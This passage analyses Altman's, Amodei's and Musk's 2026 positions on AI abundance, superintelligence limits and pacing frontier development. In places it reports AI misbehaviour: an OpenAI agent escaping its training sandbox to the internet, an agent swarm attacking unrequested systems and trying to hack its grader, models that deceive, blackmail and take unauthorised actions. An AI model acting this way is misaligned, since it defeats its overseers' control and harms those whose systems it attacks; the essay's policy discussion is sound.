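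The next mistake came in September, before release, when an OpenAI agent broke out of its sandbox, the closed environment in which the company was training it, and reached the internet. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Axios had reported an earlier two-week pause in August, which covered some reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. Later in September Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model did badly in alignment tests. Altman had suggested in 2015 that developers be required to keep advanced systems off the internet, but OpenAI began to do so for its frontier training only after the September escape. In *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), Altman told John Collison in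 October that nobody had solved the problem of confining superhuman models.

These decisions cost OpenAI something, but the pauses were short, and the company released a successor to the shelved model in November.

On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that all the leading laboratories accept limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but a laboratory would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. They argued that even if AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep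 Humans in Control*).

This is a substantial retreat from *The Gentle Singularity*, which in 2025 presented solving alignment as the step that would make it safe to hand out superintelligence. In 2026 Altman thought that even a complete solution would not be enough. That goes further than Mowshowitz's complaint that Altman had no plan for reaching one.

Besides lacking a number and an enforcer, the proposal has a technical weakness. OpenAI wants to measure progress by perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity is e raised to the average of −ln p over a long text, where p is the probability the model gives to the word that actually comes next. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so lower scores are better. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even small language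 models beat people at predicting the next word, so a limit "relative to people" can't simply be a multiple of the human score. Perplexity also describes only a single model. Altman says that swarms of agents are a new way of scaling up AI, and a laboratory could run ten thousand copies of a model while staying within the limit.

Constantin reports that OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which makes more sense than a perplexity score alone. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on educational technology, thought OpenAI's principles amounted to no limits at all, and for now he is right. If laboratories agreed on a ceiling, though, it would hurt the leaders most, because the others could catch up. OpenAI is one of the leaders, so the proposal is hard to explain as a way of holding rivals back.

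OpenAI says all laboratories must follow the same rules so that careful ones don't fall behind. In 2015 Altman gave a similar reason for entering the race, that someone would build AI anyway. That thinking is now a reason to stay in the race until the others agree to slow down. The joint limit may still be a good idea, and Amodei had announced hours earlier his own plan for slowing down.

Altman explained the change in an interview with the investment firm a16z, released on 6 December. He called himself a "natural-born tech accelerationist" and said the conclusion had been hard to accept. But he was not very confident that a laboratory could start full recursive self-improvement without something going wrong for people, so he wanted limits on "how fast and how far" it could go. He did not expect the limits to last forever, because he thought people would get smarter too, perhaps through biology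 or by connecting their brains to computers.

He also criticised how his industry had promoted abundance. According to the Chinese translation in 凤凰网's *山姆奥特曼最新访谈* (2026), he said AI companies had in effect been offering the public material wealth in exchange for their freedom, their agency and their power to shape the future. He compared this to inviting people to become happy pets, and said it was the wrong goal as well as bad communication. His own 2021 essay had come close to making that offer by promising $13,500 a year to people whose work would be done by machines, though part of the payment would have been in shares of the companies that owned the machines.

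## Dario Amodei's essays and the dispute over his call to slow down

Two years before Altman did, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, worried about how AI companies advertise the future. In 2024 he published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a long essay on what AI could do for people. He had said little about the benefits until then because he thought AI companies that talk about them can sound like propagandists, and that it is "bad for your soul" to spend too much time promoting what you sell. But he thought people needed hope as well as fear. Discourse analysts have since studied the essay, which is probably the most carefully argued version of the abundance promise by the head of an AI company.

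Amodei still promises that AI will bring abundance, but he has changed his mind about how fast the industry should move. In September 2026 he called on the whole industry to slow down, and in November he announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model.

### What intelligence can't speed up

Amodei dislikes the term AGI and writes about "powerful AI" instead. He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do at a computer, and can work on its own for days or weeks. Its developer could run millions of copies, each at ten to a hundred times human speed, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In 2024 he thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, and his essay from that year, "Machines of Loving Grace", is about the five to ten years after it arrives.

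Amodei rejects two views of those years. The first is that a literal singularity will occur, in which the geniuses transform the world within days. He replies that building hardware and running experiments takes time. The second is that superhuman intelligence will add very little, because data and institutions already limit the pace of progress. He finds this just as implausible, since he can think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very clever people would solve much faster.

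To judge between these views, Amodei borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. The marginal return to an input is the extra output from one more unit of it when the other inputs stay the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei suggests applying this idea to intelligence by asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon.

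Amodei lists five limits on what powerful AI could achieve. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Data may be scarce, as in particle physics, where researchers have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are chaotic, so even a superb mind could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can. Laws, habits and respect for other people's rights rule out many shortcuts. Finally, nobody can break the laws of physics. Amodei expects these limits to matter most at first. Later, AI could get around some of them, for example by inventing laboratory methods that replace animal experiments.

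This improves on Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns because it explains what would slow progress. The argument already includes Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks.

### A century of biology in ten years

Amodei, who started his career as a biologist, applies the idea in most detail to biology. He argues that a very small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, account for more than half of the field's progress. Most are tools for measuring or changing living things, such as genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and the gene-editing technique CRISPR.

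Amodei thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. The same few people tend to make them repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many discoveries also came later than they could have. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Many successful projects also started out small and neglected, so a lack of money did not hold the field back. Since most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, AI systems could pursue many of them at once. Ten times the usual rate for five to ten years gives 50 to 100 years of progress, which Amodei calls the "compressed 21st century".

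Amodei doubts that AI could make a hundred years of progress in biology in one year, because some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. If a discovery needs five experiments in a row and each takes a year, it takes five years no matter how many AI geniuses work on it.

The weakest step in the argument is from faster discoveries to faster progress overall. Suppose the big discoveries drive half of all progress and speed up tenfold, while the other half, the slow work of testing and refining, continues at its current pace. If the two halves simply add up, biology moves 5.5 times as fast, and five to ten years bring about 28 to 55 years of progress. If every discovery has to pass through the slow half before it helps anyone, biology moves only 1.8 times as fast, and the same period brings 9 to 18 years of progress. Getting 50 to 100 years requires nearly everything to speed up,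 which Amodei expects. He has in mind a virtual biologist that designs experiments and directs the people or robots who run them, as well as analysing data, and he says the usual mistake is to think of AI only as a tool for analysis.

Clinical trials are the most obvious step that could stay slow. Amodei argues that they take so long mainly because most new drugs barely work, so companies need huge studies to detect any effect. The number of patients a trial needs does fall with the square of the effect, so a drug that works ten times as well needs roughly a hundredth as many. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for Covid-19 in nine months. He therefore assumes about a year per drug and "a few tries". But a large effect doesn't shorten the wait for side effects that appear after five years, and treatments for ageing would take especially long to test.

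Amodei's later figures are less encouraging. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he says a drug candidate typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline. At that speed, there is time for only one attempt in a decade. He also warns that AI will jam the system unless governments reform it. He wants regulators to prepare to accept AI predictions in place of some animal tests, and simulated control groups in place of some patients. The compressed century therefore depends on legislators and drug agencies as well as AI.

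If it happens, he expects it to bring prevention or treatment of nearly all infectious disease, cures for most mental illness, at least 95% fewer cancer deaths, and a human lifespan of about 150 years. He got these figures partly by extending past trends, and they are somewhat generous. Cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that rate, they would fall by 87% in a century and take 148 years to fall by 95%. He calls a doubling of the lifespan "on trend" because life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75. As he admits, that happened mostly because fewer children died, which can't happen twice. Another doubling would require slowing ageing itself, so the trend is little evidence that it is possible.

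Amodei has kept to the same dates. In 2024 he thought the changes he described might happen in 7 to 12 years, or between 2031 and 2036. In September 2026 he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, which gives the same range.

The larger gap in the essay is that the AI hardly improves after it arrives. In a footnote, Amodei accepts that powerful AI will probably help to build more powerful AI, but he predicts a smaller effect than readers might imagine. Two years later, he gave that effect as his first reason for wanting to slow down.

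### From limited rules to binding ones

Amodei wrote about the dangers at similar length in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He asked readers to imagine that a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appeared in about 2027. A national security adviser would have five worries about this country. It might have hostile aims of its own. Terrorists might get its help. A dictator or a company might use it to seize power. Even if it only traded peacefully, it might put most people out of work, and the speed of change might destabilise society in ways nobody had foreseen.

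Amodei took a middle position on the first worry. He thought it was plainly wrong to say that training AI to obey keeps it from turning against people, since researchers had already seen models deceive, blackmail and cheat. But he also rejected the argument that disaster is almost inevitable because AI systems trained on many different goals will learn to seek power, which helps with nearly all of them. He replied that a tidy story about incentives is not proof, and that the argument assumes a machine that single-mindedly pursues one goal. In practice, he wrote, models pick up a wide range of humanlike personalities from their training text.

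The argument doesn't need a single goal, because power is as useful to a system with a hundred goals as to a system with one. Amodei's stronger point is that people are bad at predicting from first principles what training will produce. But he acknowledged that this uncertainty also makes it hard to rule out dangerous behavior. For example, a model might conclude that it was playing a video game in which the aim was to defeat everyone else.

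In January he argued that governments should act "as surgically as possible", because rules can destroy economic value and coerce people who may turn out to be right that the risks are small. He wanted limited rules until evidence supported stronger ones. But in the same essay he wrote that AI might be only one or two years from building its own successors without help. Congress can take several years to pass a law, so if that forecast were right, a law that waited for the evidence could come too late.

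By June he had reached much the same conclusion. *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that governments' first steps are at least a year behind the technology. Amodei attributed the change to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose skill at hacking had alarmed the cybersecurity world. Until then Anthropic had mainly supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois that require developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Amodei now wanted something like the US Federal Aviation Administration, which keeps unsafe aircraft out of the air. Outside testers would examine every model built with more than a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse, and the government could block or reverse a release.

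In the same month, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to be able to slow or temporarily pause AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The day before, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments should set the rules instead of companies acting alone. In July, 1,386 employees of the leading companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. "Pacing" became the industry's word for slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up.

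### Why now and not in 2023

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. He begins with his personal reasons for wanting AI soon. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he himself survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He then argues that companies must improve their models more slowly.

Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. Some of the agents sacrificed themselves for the group, and the swarm tried to hack the program that was grading its work. The damage was small, but Amodei feared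 that in 6 to 12 months, between March and September 2027, a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

A 2023 open letter called for a pause in training the largest models. Amodei says this "made little sense" at the time because researchers could not have used the pause well. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively, and he compares studying them for alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models have the faults that researchers need to understand, and that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

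This is essentially Bostrom's "swift to harbor, slow to berth", and it also works only if the people who hurried are willing to stop. It considers only one use of the time a pause would provide. Legislators, courts and security engineers also work slowly, and Amodei complained in June that policy had fallen behind. A pause in 2023 might have helped policy keep up. He could answer that few legislators would have used the time, because the danger was still hypothetical and nobody knew what rules to write, and he would probably be right about most of them.

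The call to slow down is consistent with his promise of cures. Roughly three-quarters of a percent of people die each year. Even if AI would prevent every death from the day it arrived, a year's delay would be worth it for people now alive if it cut the risk of AI killing everyone by about three-quarters of a percentage point. Anyone who thinks the risk is serious and that safety research works should accept that trade.

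Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each leading company gives outside evaluators employee-level access so they can report incidents and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whether or not others did. Next, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments, since some kinds of coordination raise legal problems. Finally, democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian states and find ways to verify them. He also wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips.

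*'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips, had spoken against a slowdown two days earlier.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build it first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He objects to treating AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, since the odds depend on how carefully people build it. On this view, Anthropic exists to improve everyone's odds through a "race to the top", in which a company that behaves responsibly attracts good staff and customers, and its rivals copy it to win them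 back. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

### What Anthropic gave up

Anthropic had already paused some training once before the September essay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that it stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents in which its models took unauthorised actions. The models were running without their normal cyber safeguards as part of a test. Axios reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each team had to meet certain security criteria before going back.

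In the November essay, Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He said no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from the teams that advance its models to projects such as alignment, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making later models more capable.

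Amodei wants the law to require a longer version of that wait, initially 60 to 90 days, as a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. His outline for legislation also includes risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, and a power to block models whose safeguards are inadequate for their capabilities.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated how much time these measures would gain. He works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that models how AI research speeds up as AI takes it over. In the group's model, the six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, an estimate Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the company should have better methods to use when the training run starts.

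The waiting period has a larger effect, as long as companies continue to observe it for every new model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate how much the waiting period would delay superintelligence.

| Wait before a new model helps with research | Delay until AI research is fully automated (Lifland) | Delay until nearly all white-collar work is automated (Lifland) | Delay until superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
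|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

Researchers lose little by waiting, because they keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, gaining one year would require waiting about 174 days. It would actually take longer, because each extra day of waiting gains less than the last. These figures come from one model of an unprecedented process, so the exact numbers aren't very reliable. But the gap between four months and two years is large enough that it would remain even if the estimates were substantially wrong.

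Häggström (2026) was scathing in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. After the first essay, he had compared the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50. "You need to stop the car!" he had written. After the second essay, he thought 85 would have been more accurate than 50. Lifland also wants a pause, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. He would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, and resume slowly only if that failed. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years, much longer than the American lead over China.

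These estimates measure only the delay in capabilities. A company could use six weeks to make its models much harder to steal, which would be worthwhile even if the pause delayed a model by only three days. Outsiders can't currently tell whether Anthropic really gave up six weeks of pretraining, though embedded evaluators could. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside would expose a fake pause.

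### Are the warnings a sales pitch?

Many commentators think the warnings serve the companies that issue them, and some say they advertise the product. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* points out that Anthropic raised $30 billion seventeen days after Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, and says of the essay that "it’s a pitch deck too". On this view, investors infer that a technology that could destabilise civilisation must be powerful and that a company that worries about it must be responsible, and both are reasons to invest.

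The timing proves little, because investors rarely agree on $30 billion in seventeen days. The essay probably didn't bring about the deal, though Amodei may have known it was coming. Anthropic also raises money so often that almost anything he publishes will come shortly before a funding round. The New Republic made a better argument, that his remedies were too modest for someone who believed civilisation might be one or two years from such a danger. That was fair at the time, but he has since called for a legal speed limit and for the government to have the power to block models, as one would expect if he meant his warning.

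Others say the warnings distract from harm that AI already does. Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that, whatever the executives believe, warnings about extinction give them "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with the damage their products already do. The warnings came just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. This charge is harder to make against Amodei, since his June essay also covers unemployment, mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and proposes taxes and new civil liberties. But he does treat hostility to data centres as "largely a symbol or outlet for broader economic anxieties about AI", and people who object to a data centre near their homes may well feel that this avoids their complaint.

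The third charge is regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. Ahmed (2026), in *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid*, accuses AI companies of using unproven warnings of extinction to justify restrictions on smaller rivals. Some of Amodei's proposals would help Anthropic against its competitors. Anthropic already does much of the testing he wants to make compulsory, and a fixed cost hurts a small company more than a large one. Limits on chip exports hold back its Chinese competitors.

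But two of Amodei's positions don't fit regulatory capture. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as wanting a federal law that leaves states free to pass stricter rules in most areas and doesn't protect companies that comply with it from being sued. A firm trying to capture its regulator would ask for one mild national law and a legal shield. OpenAI had complained a year earlier about the prospect of fifty different sets of state rules.

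In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) gives the fullest defence of the warnings and argues against all these theories. He says experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried, citing a survey of AI researchers along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the inventors of deep learning. Some people also gave up a lot of money to issue warnings. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it.

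His second reason is that the executives had the same fears before they had companies. On 27 October 2013, when Amodei did not yet work in technology, he, Yudkowsky and others discussed strategy for preventing an AI catastrophe, and a 62-page record of the conversation survives. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei said on a podcast that he hoped AI organisations would cooperate on safety as their numbers grew. He hired a former public-interest lawyer, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body. According to Hedley, Greg Brockman kept asking how this would help OpenAI raise money and win.

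This is the best evidence in the dispute. It shows that Amodei worried about AI long before he could profit from it, and that nine years ago he favoured something like his present remedy, when it made him unpopular with his own management. People could still say that he has since found his fears useful. His worry also didn't keep him from helping to lead OpenAI's work in those same years on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that did much to start the commercial race.

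Alexander's third reason is that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb", since warnings invite the regulation and public anger that companies normally try to avoid. Lennard herself notes that AI stocks fell while the executives were calling for a slowdown. Parekh reports that the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June. It is hard for a company to object to this when its chief executive keeps describing such models as dangerous. Amodei has also rejected the view, popular in the industry, that AI needs "better marketing". He thinks people are worried because the risks are real.

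Still, warnings can be good for business without being a marketing ploy. Anthropic has built its reputation on caution, and Amodei makes clear in his own account of the race to the top that customers and recruits value that reputation. Someone who profits from responsible behaviour may still be sincere, but outsiders will find it hard to tell whether conviction or profit came first.

### Sincere, and in charge

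Dave Karpf, who has studied the manifestos of technology executives for years, accepts that Amodei means what he writes, but argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) that this doesn't qualify him to decide how fast AI should go. Karpf expects Amodei to revise the proposals whenever they get in Anthropic's way, and thinks Amodei's concern already takes second place to commercial ambition. In September Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf wrote that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public."

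Karpf's best example is the embedded evaluators. He argues that if Anthropic's backers pay them as much as its engineers earn, they depend on the company, and if they are paid less, they will eventually apply for a job there. He compares them with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the energy company Enron before it collapsed. He thinks such monitoring works in banks only because governments require it, and he accuses Amodei of trusting the industry to regulate itself.

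That last accusation is unfair, because Amodei asked governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory for every leading company. But Karpf's comparison is stronger than he makes it. American law required audits of Enron's accounts, and the auditors still failed, in part because Enron paid them. A legal duty doesn't solve the problem if the company picks and pays its own inspectors. Amodei's June proposal would allow either a government agency or government-licensed private testers to do the work, and the agency looks safer.

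Amodei has made a similar case against people in his position. Quartz summarised his January essay as arguing that AI is so tempting a prize that nobody in the race can be trusted to slow it down. He presumably includes himself, which may be why he keeps asking for laws, though until there are any he decides for himself how much care is enough.

Amodei may also be rationalising without knowing it. In 2023, when Anthropic was behind OpenAI, he saw little sense in a pause. By September 2026, when Karpf thought Anthropic was winning, Amodei favoured pacing. His stated reasons for the change are good, but a speed limit that applies to everyone leaves the leader in front, whereas a fixed ceiling on capability of the kind Altman proposed would let the others catch up. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which makes it easier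 for rivals to accept and for the leader to propose.

The stock market listing fits this pattern. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic went public on 19 November, in the largest initial public offering on record. Amodei announced the training delay eleven days later. The shares had briefly fallen below their $83 offer price the week before, but they rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the day of the essay, according to a Reuters report relayed in *AI: Dario's ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026). One morning's trading could have many causes, but investors would have sold if they had expected the delay to cost Anthropic much, so the price fits the estimate that the delay will postpone very little. The September essay is harder to explain as salesmanship, because it came before the sale and few companies tell future shareholders that the company should grow more slowly.

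Going public also makes it harder for Anthropic to slow down later, because it now has shareholders who invested expecting growth. The company is a public benefit corporation, so it can legally pursue a mission as well as profit, and it has an independent trust meant to hold it to that mission. It is not yet known what the trust would do if a longer pause threatened the share price.

A reader of StanislavKrym's post put the case for staying in the race in numbers. Suppose there is an 80% chance that things go well if Anthropic gets to advanced AI first, and a 60% chance if somebody else does. Then Anthropic shouldn't stop alone. But this leaves out the effect that Anthropic has on the race. Let w be the chance that it comes first if it stays in, and let d be the amount by which its presence lowers everyone's chance of success, because one more strong competitor makes all of them hurry. Staying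 in is better only if

w × (0.8 − 0.6) > d

If w is one in three, the left side is about 0.07, so Anthropic should leave if d, the harm from its presence, is more than seven percentage points. Amodei accepts that Anthropic speeds up the field by being ahead, but he thinks the race to the top makes up for this because other companies copy Anthropic's safety practices. In that case, d could even be negative. Mowshowitz doubts this because he thinks Anthropic's standards are still woefully inadequate, so its rivals are learning to race but not how to be safe.

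The answer depends on how much safer Anthropic is than its competitors and how much it makes them hurry. Amodei, its chief executive, knows more than most people about both, but he also has more reason than almost anyone to misjudge them in his own favour. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who shared Amodei's fears, quit in September, probably giving up millions of dollars in shares. He said the company was "gambling with our lives".

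## Elon Musk's promise of universal high income and the economics behind it

Elon Musk was one of the company heads who publicly agreed with Amodei's call to slow down. Seventeen days later, on 29 September 2026, he sat beside Donald Trump at a White House meeting of technology executives and told reporters that by far the most likely outcome of AI was an "age of abundance" with "universal high income". Kanchwala (2026), in *Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance*, reports that Amodei spoke of "very real risks" at the same event.

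A universal basic income is a regular payment that gives everyone enough to live on. Musk promises a "universal high income" instead, because he expects AI and robots to produce so much that everyone can live well. Hilotin (2026), in *Elon Musk*, traces the phrase to a 2023 conversation with Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, in which Musk did not explain how a high income would differ from a basic one. At the White House, Musk said that robots and superintelligence could give everyone in the world better medical care than anyone present had, himself included.

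### From sustainable energy to "amazing abundance"

For years, Tesla's stated mission was to speed up the world's move to sustainable energy. Tesla's *Master Plan Part IV* (2025) changed the goal to "sustainable abundance". The plan combines batteries, solar power, self-driving cars and Optimus, a humanoid robot meant to take over dull and dangerous work. Tesla wrote that "growth is infinite" and that eliminating scarcity would be extremely difficult. The plan gave no dates, prices or quantities.

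Tesla's guiding principle that "growth is infinite" is literally false, because nothing that uses energy can grow forever. The world uses about 20 terawatts, and about 174,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth. If energy use grew by 10% a year, it would exceed all of that sunlight in about 95 years. This limit is too far off to matter to Tesla's plans, and the value of what people make can grow faster than the energy it takes.

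On Christmas Eve 2025, Musk announced on X that he was changing "sustainable" to "amazing" in Tesla's mission, which he called "more joyful" (Benzinga, 2025). Electrek's *Elon Musk drops ‘sustainable’ from Tesla’s mission* (2025) treated the change as the last step in Tesla's drift away from its environmental purpose. Musk explained it to investors on a January earnings call, transcribed in CapEdge's *TSLA*. He said the best future he could think of was one in which people could have whatever they wanted, including excellent medical care, and nature stayed beautiful. He added that he was open to other ideas.

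Tesla's car business was shrinking at the time. SiliconANGLE's *Tesla earnings top estimates as Musk pivots company from cars to robots* (2026) reported revenue of $24.9 billion for the last quarter of 2025, down 3% from a year earlier. On the same call, according to Fortune (2026), Musk defended Tesla's decision to invest in xAI, his AI company, by saying many shareholders had asked for it.

By the shareholder meeting of 3 December 2026, the slogan had become "Accelerate Amazing Abundance". According to the Chinese outlet 财闻, Musk said he wanted *Star Trek*, not *The Terminator*, and that superintelligence combined with robotics was the only path to a good future he could foresee. If it is the only path, nobody has a good reason to refuse superintelligence, however dangerous it is. But people could also use less capable AI, as Altman now proposes.

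Musk says that about a million people die in traffic each year and that self-driving cars could eventually save nearly all of them. This is a version of the argument that delay causes deaths, and it doesn't require superintelligence. Tesla reports that its driverless taxis have covered 10 million miles and that they injured nobody between January and October 2026. That is encouraging, but about one person dies per 80 million miles driven in the United States, so 10 million miles is far too few to show how many lives the cars would save.

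### What the promise is worth to Tesla and to Musk

Investors value Tesla mostly for products it has barely begun to sell. According to Tesla's *Schedule 14A* (2025), a presentation to shareholders, the company was worth $1,078 billion in September 2025, about 180 times the $5.9 billion it had earned over the previous year. At 25 times profit, a generous price for a carmaker, it would have been worth about $150 billion. The other $930 billion or so reflected investors' expectations about the future. An earlier Fortune article, *5 Tesla takeaways as shares ‘become completely divorced from the fundamentals’* (Mathews, 2025), noted that annual car sales had just fallen for the first time in a decade.

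Musk guessed in December 2026 that Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, would one day supply about 80% of the company's revenue, its Cybercab robotaxi 15%, and everything else 5%. Yicai, a Chinese business news service, pointed out that most of the revenue still comes from selling cars. Musk had told investors in January 2025 that the robots could eventually bring in more than $10 trillion in revenue (Fortune, 2025). If each robot sold for $25,000, Tesla would have to sell 400 million a year to reach that figure. The production line it is starting up in Fremont, California, has a final target of one million a year.

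Musk's pay depends on the same bet. Tesla published the master plan on 1 September 2025, and its board granted him a new share award two days later. According to Tesla's annual filing, the board designed the award to motivate him to carry out the plan. Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, described the award as "bringing to life the Master Plan IV". Shareholders approved it that November with more than 75% of the votes cast, according to Meridian Compensation Partners (2025).

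The award has twelve equal parts, which together amount to 12% of the company. To earn each part, Musk has to raise Tesla's market value to a new level, from $2 trillion for the first to $8.5 trillion for the last, and meet one more of twelve operating targets. Four of the targets concern products:

- 20 million cars delivered
- 10 million active subscriptions to Tesla's driving software
- one million robots delivered
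- one million robotaxis in commercial operation

The other eight are levels of adjusted EBITDA, a measure of profit before interest, tax and some other costs. They run from $50 billion to $400 billion a year, compared with Tesla's figure of about $15 billion in the year to June 2025. At a market value of $8.5 trillion, the whole award would be worth about $1 trillion, or about $880 billion after Musk pays the required $334.09 a share.

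Investor enthusiasm could earn Musk part of the award before Tesla delivers a single robot or reaches any of the profit targets. Tesla has delivered over 10 million cars, so it is halfway to the first target, and a *New York Times* article reproduced by Tesla argued that the rest did not look difficult. If Tesla reaches its car and subscription targets and investors value it at $2.5 trillion, Musk earns two parts of the award, worth about $26 billion after the required payment. He must stay for years to collect, and the share price has to hold. To earn more than four parts, he also needs Tesla to meet profit targets, because there are only four product targets. When Tesla reported on the award in April 2026, he had not earned any of it.

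So Musk gains when investors believe in abundance, which is a good reason to discount what he tells them, but it doesn't show that he made the idea up for them. He talked about universal high income in 2023, two years before the award, and he feared superintelligence more than a decade before Tesla put it in a plan. Tesla's use of the idea changed in 2025. Tesla's *Building a World of Amazing Abundance* (2026) asks shareholders to re-elect Musk and two other directors so that the company can create "amazing abundance for all while generating extraordinary value for you as a shareholder".

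Those two aims are easier to reconcile than they look. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value their innovations created, and that most of the rest went to customers. If Tesla earned $400 billion a year and that were 2% of the value it created, everyone else would gain nearly $20 trillion a year. But innovators keep so little because competitors copy them and prices fall. Anyone who buys Tesla shares at an $8.5 trillion valuation is betting that competitors will be slow to copy Tesla and push prices down.

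### Building what he fears

Musk has warned about AI for longer than almost any other business leader. In 2014 he compared developing it to "summoning the demon". In 2017 he told US state governors that AI was a fundamental risk to civilisation and asked them to regulate it early. He signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. In March 2024 he put the chance that AI would end humanity at 10 or 20%, but said the likely good outcome outweighed the bad one.

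Musk incorporated xAI in the same month that he signed the pause letter. He has given several explanations for building AI despite fearing it. He gave one of them to young founders in June 2025, saying that he had put off working on AI and robots until he realised they were coming with or without him, and that he would rather take part than watch. Altman had also argued that AI was coming regardless when he proposed OpenAI in 2015. Musk's preference for taking part concerns his own enjoyment and doesn't show that anyone else would benefit. He was even more candid at the launch of Grok 4 that July, when he said that even if AI turned out badly, he would at least like to be alive to see it.

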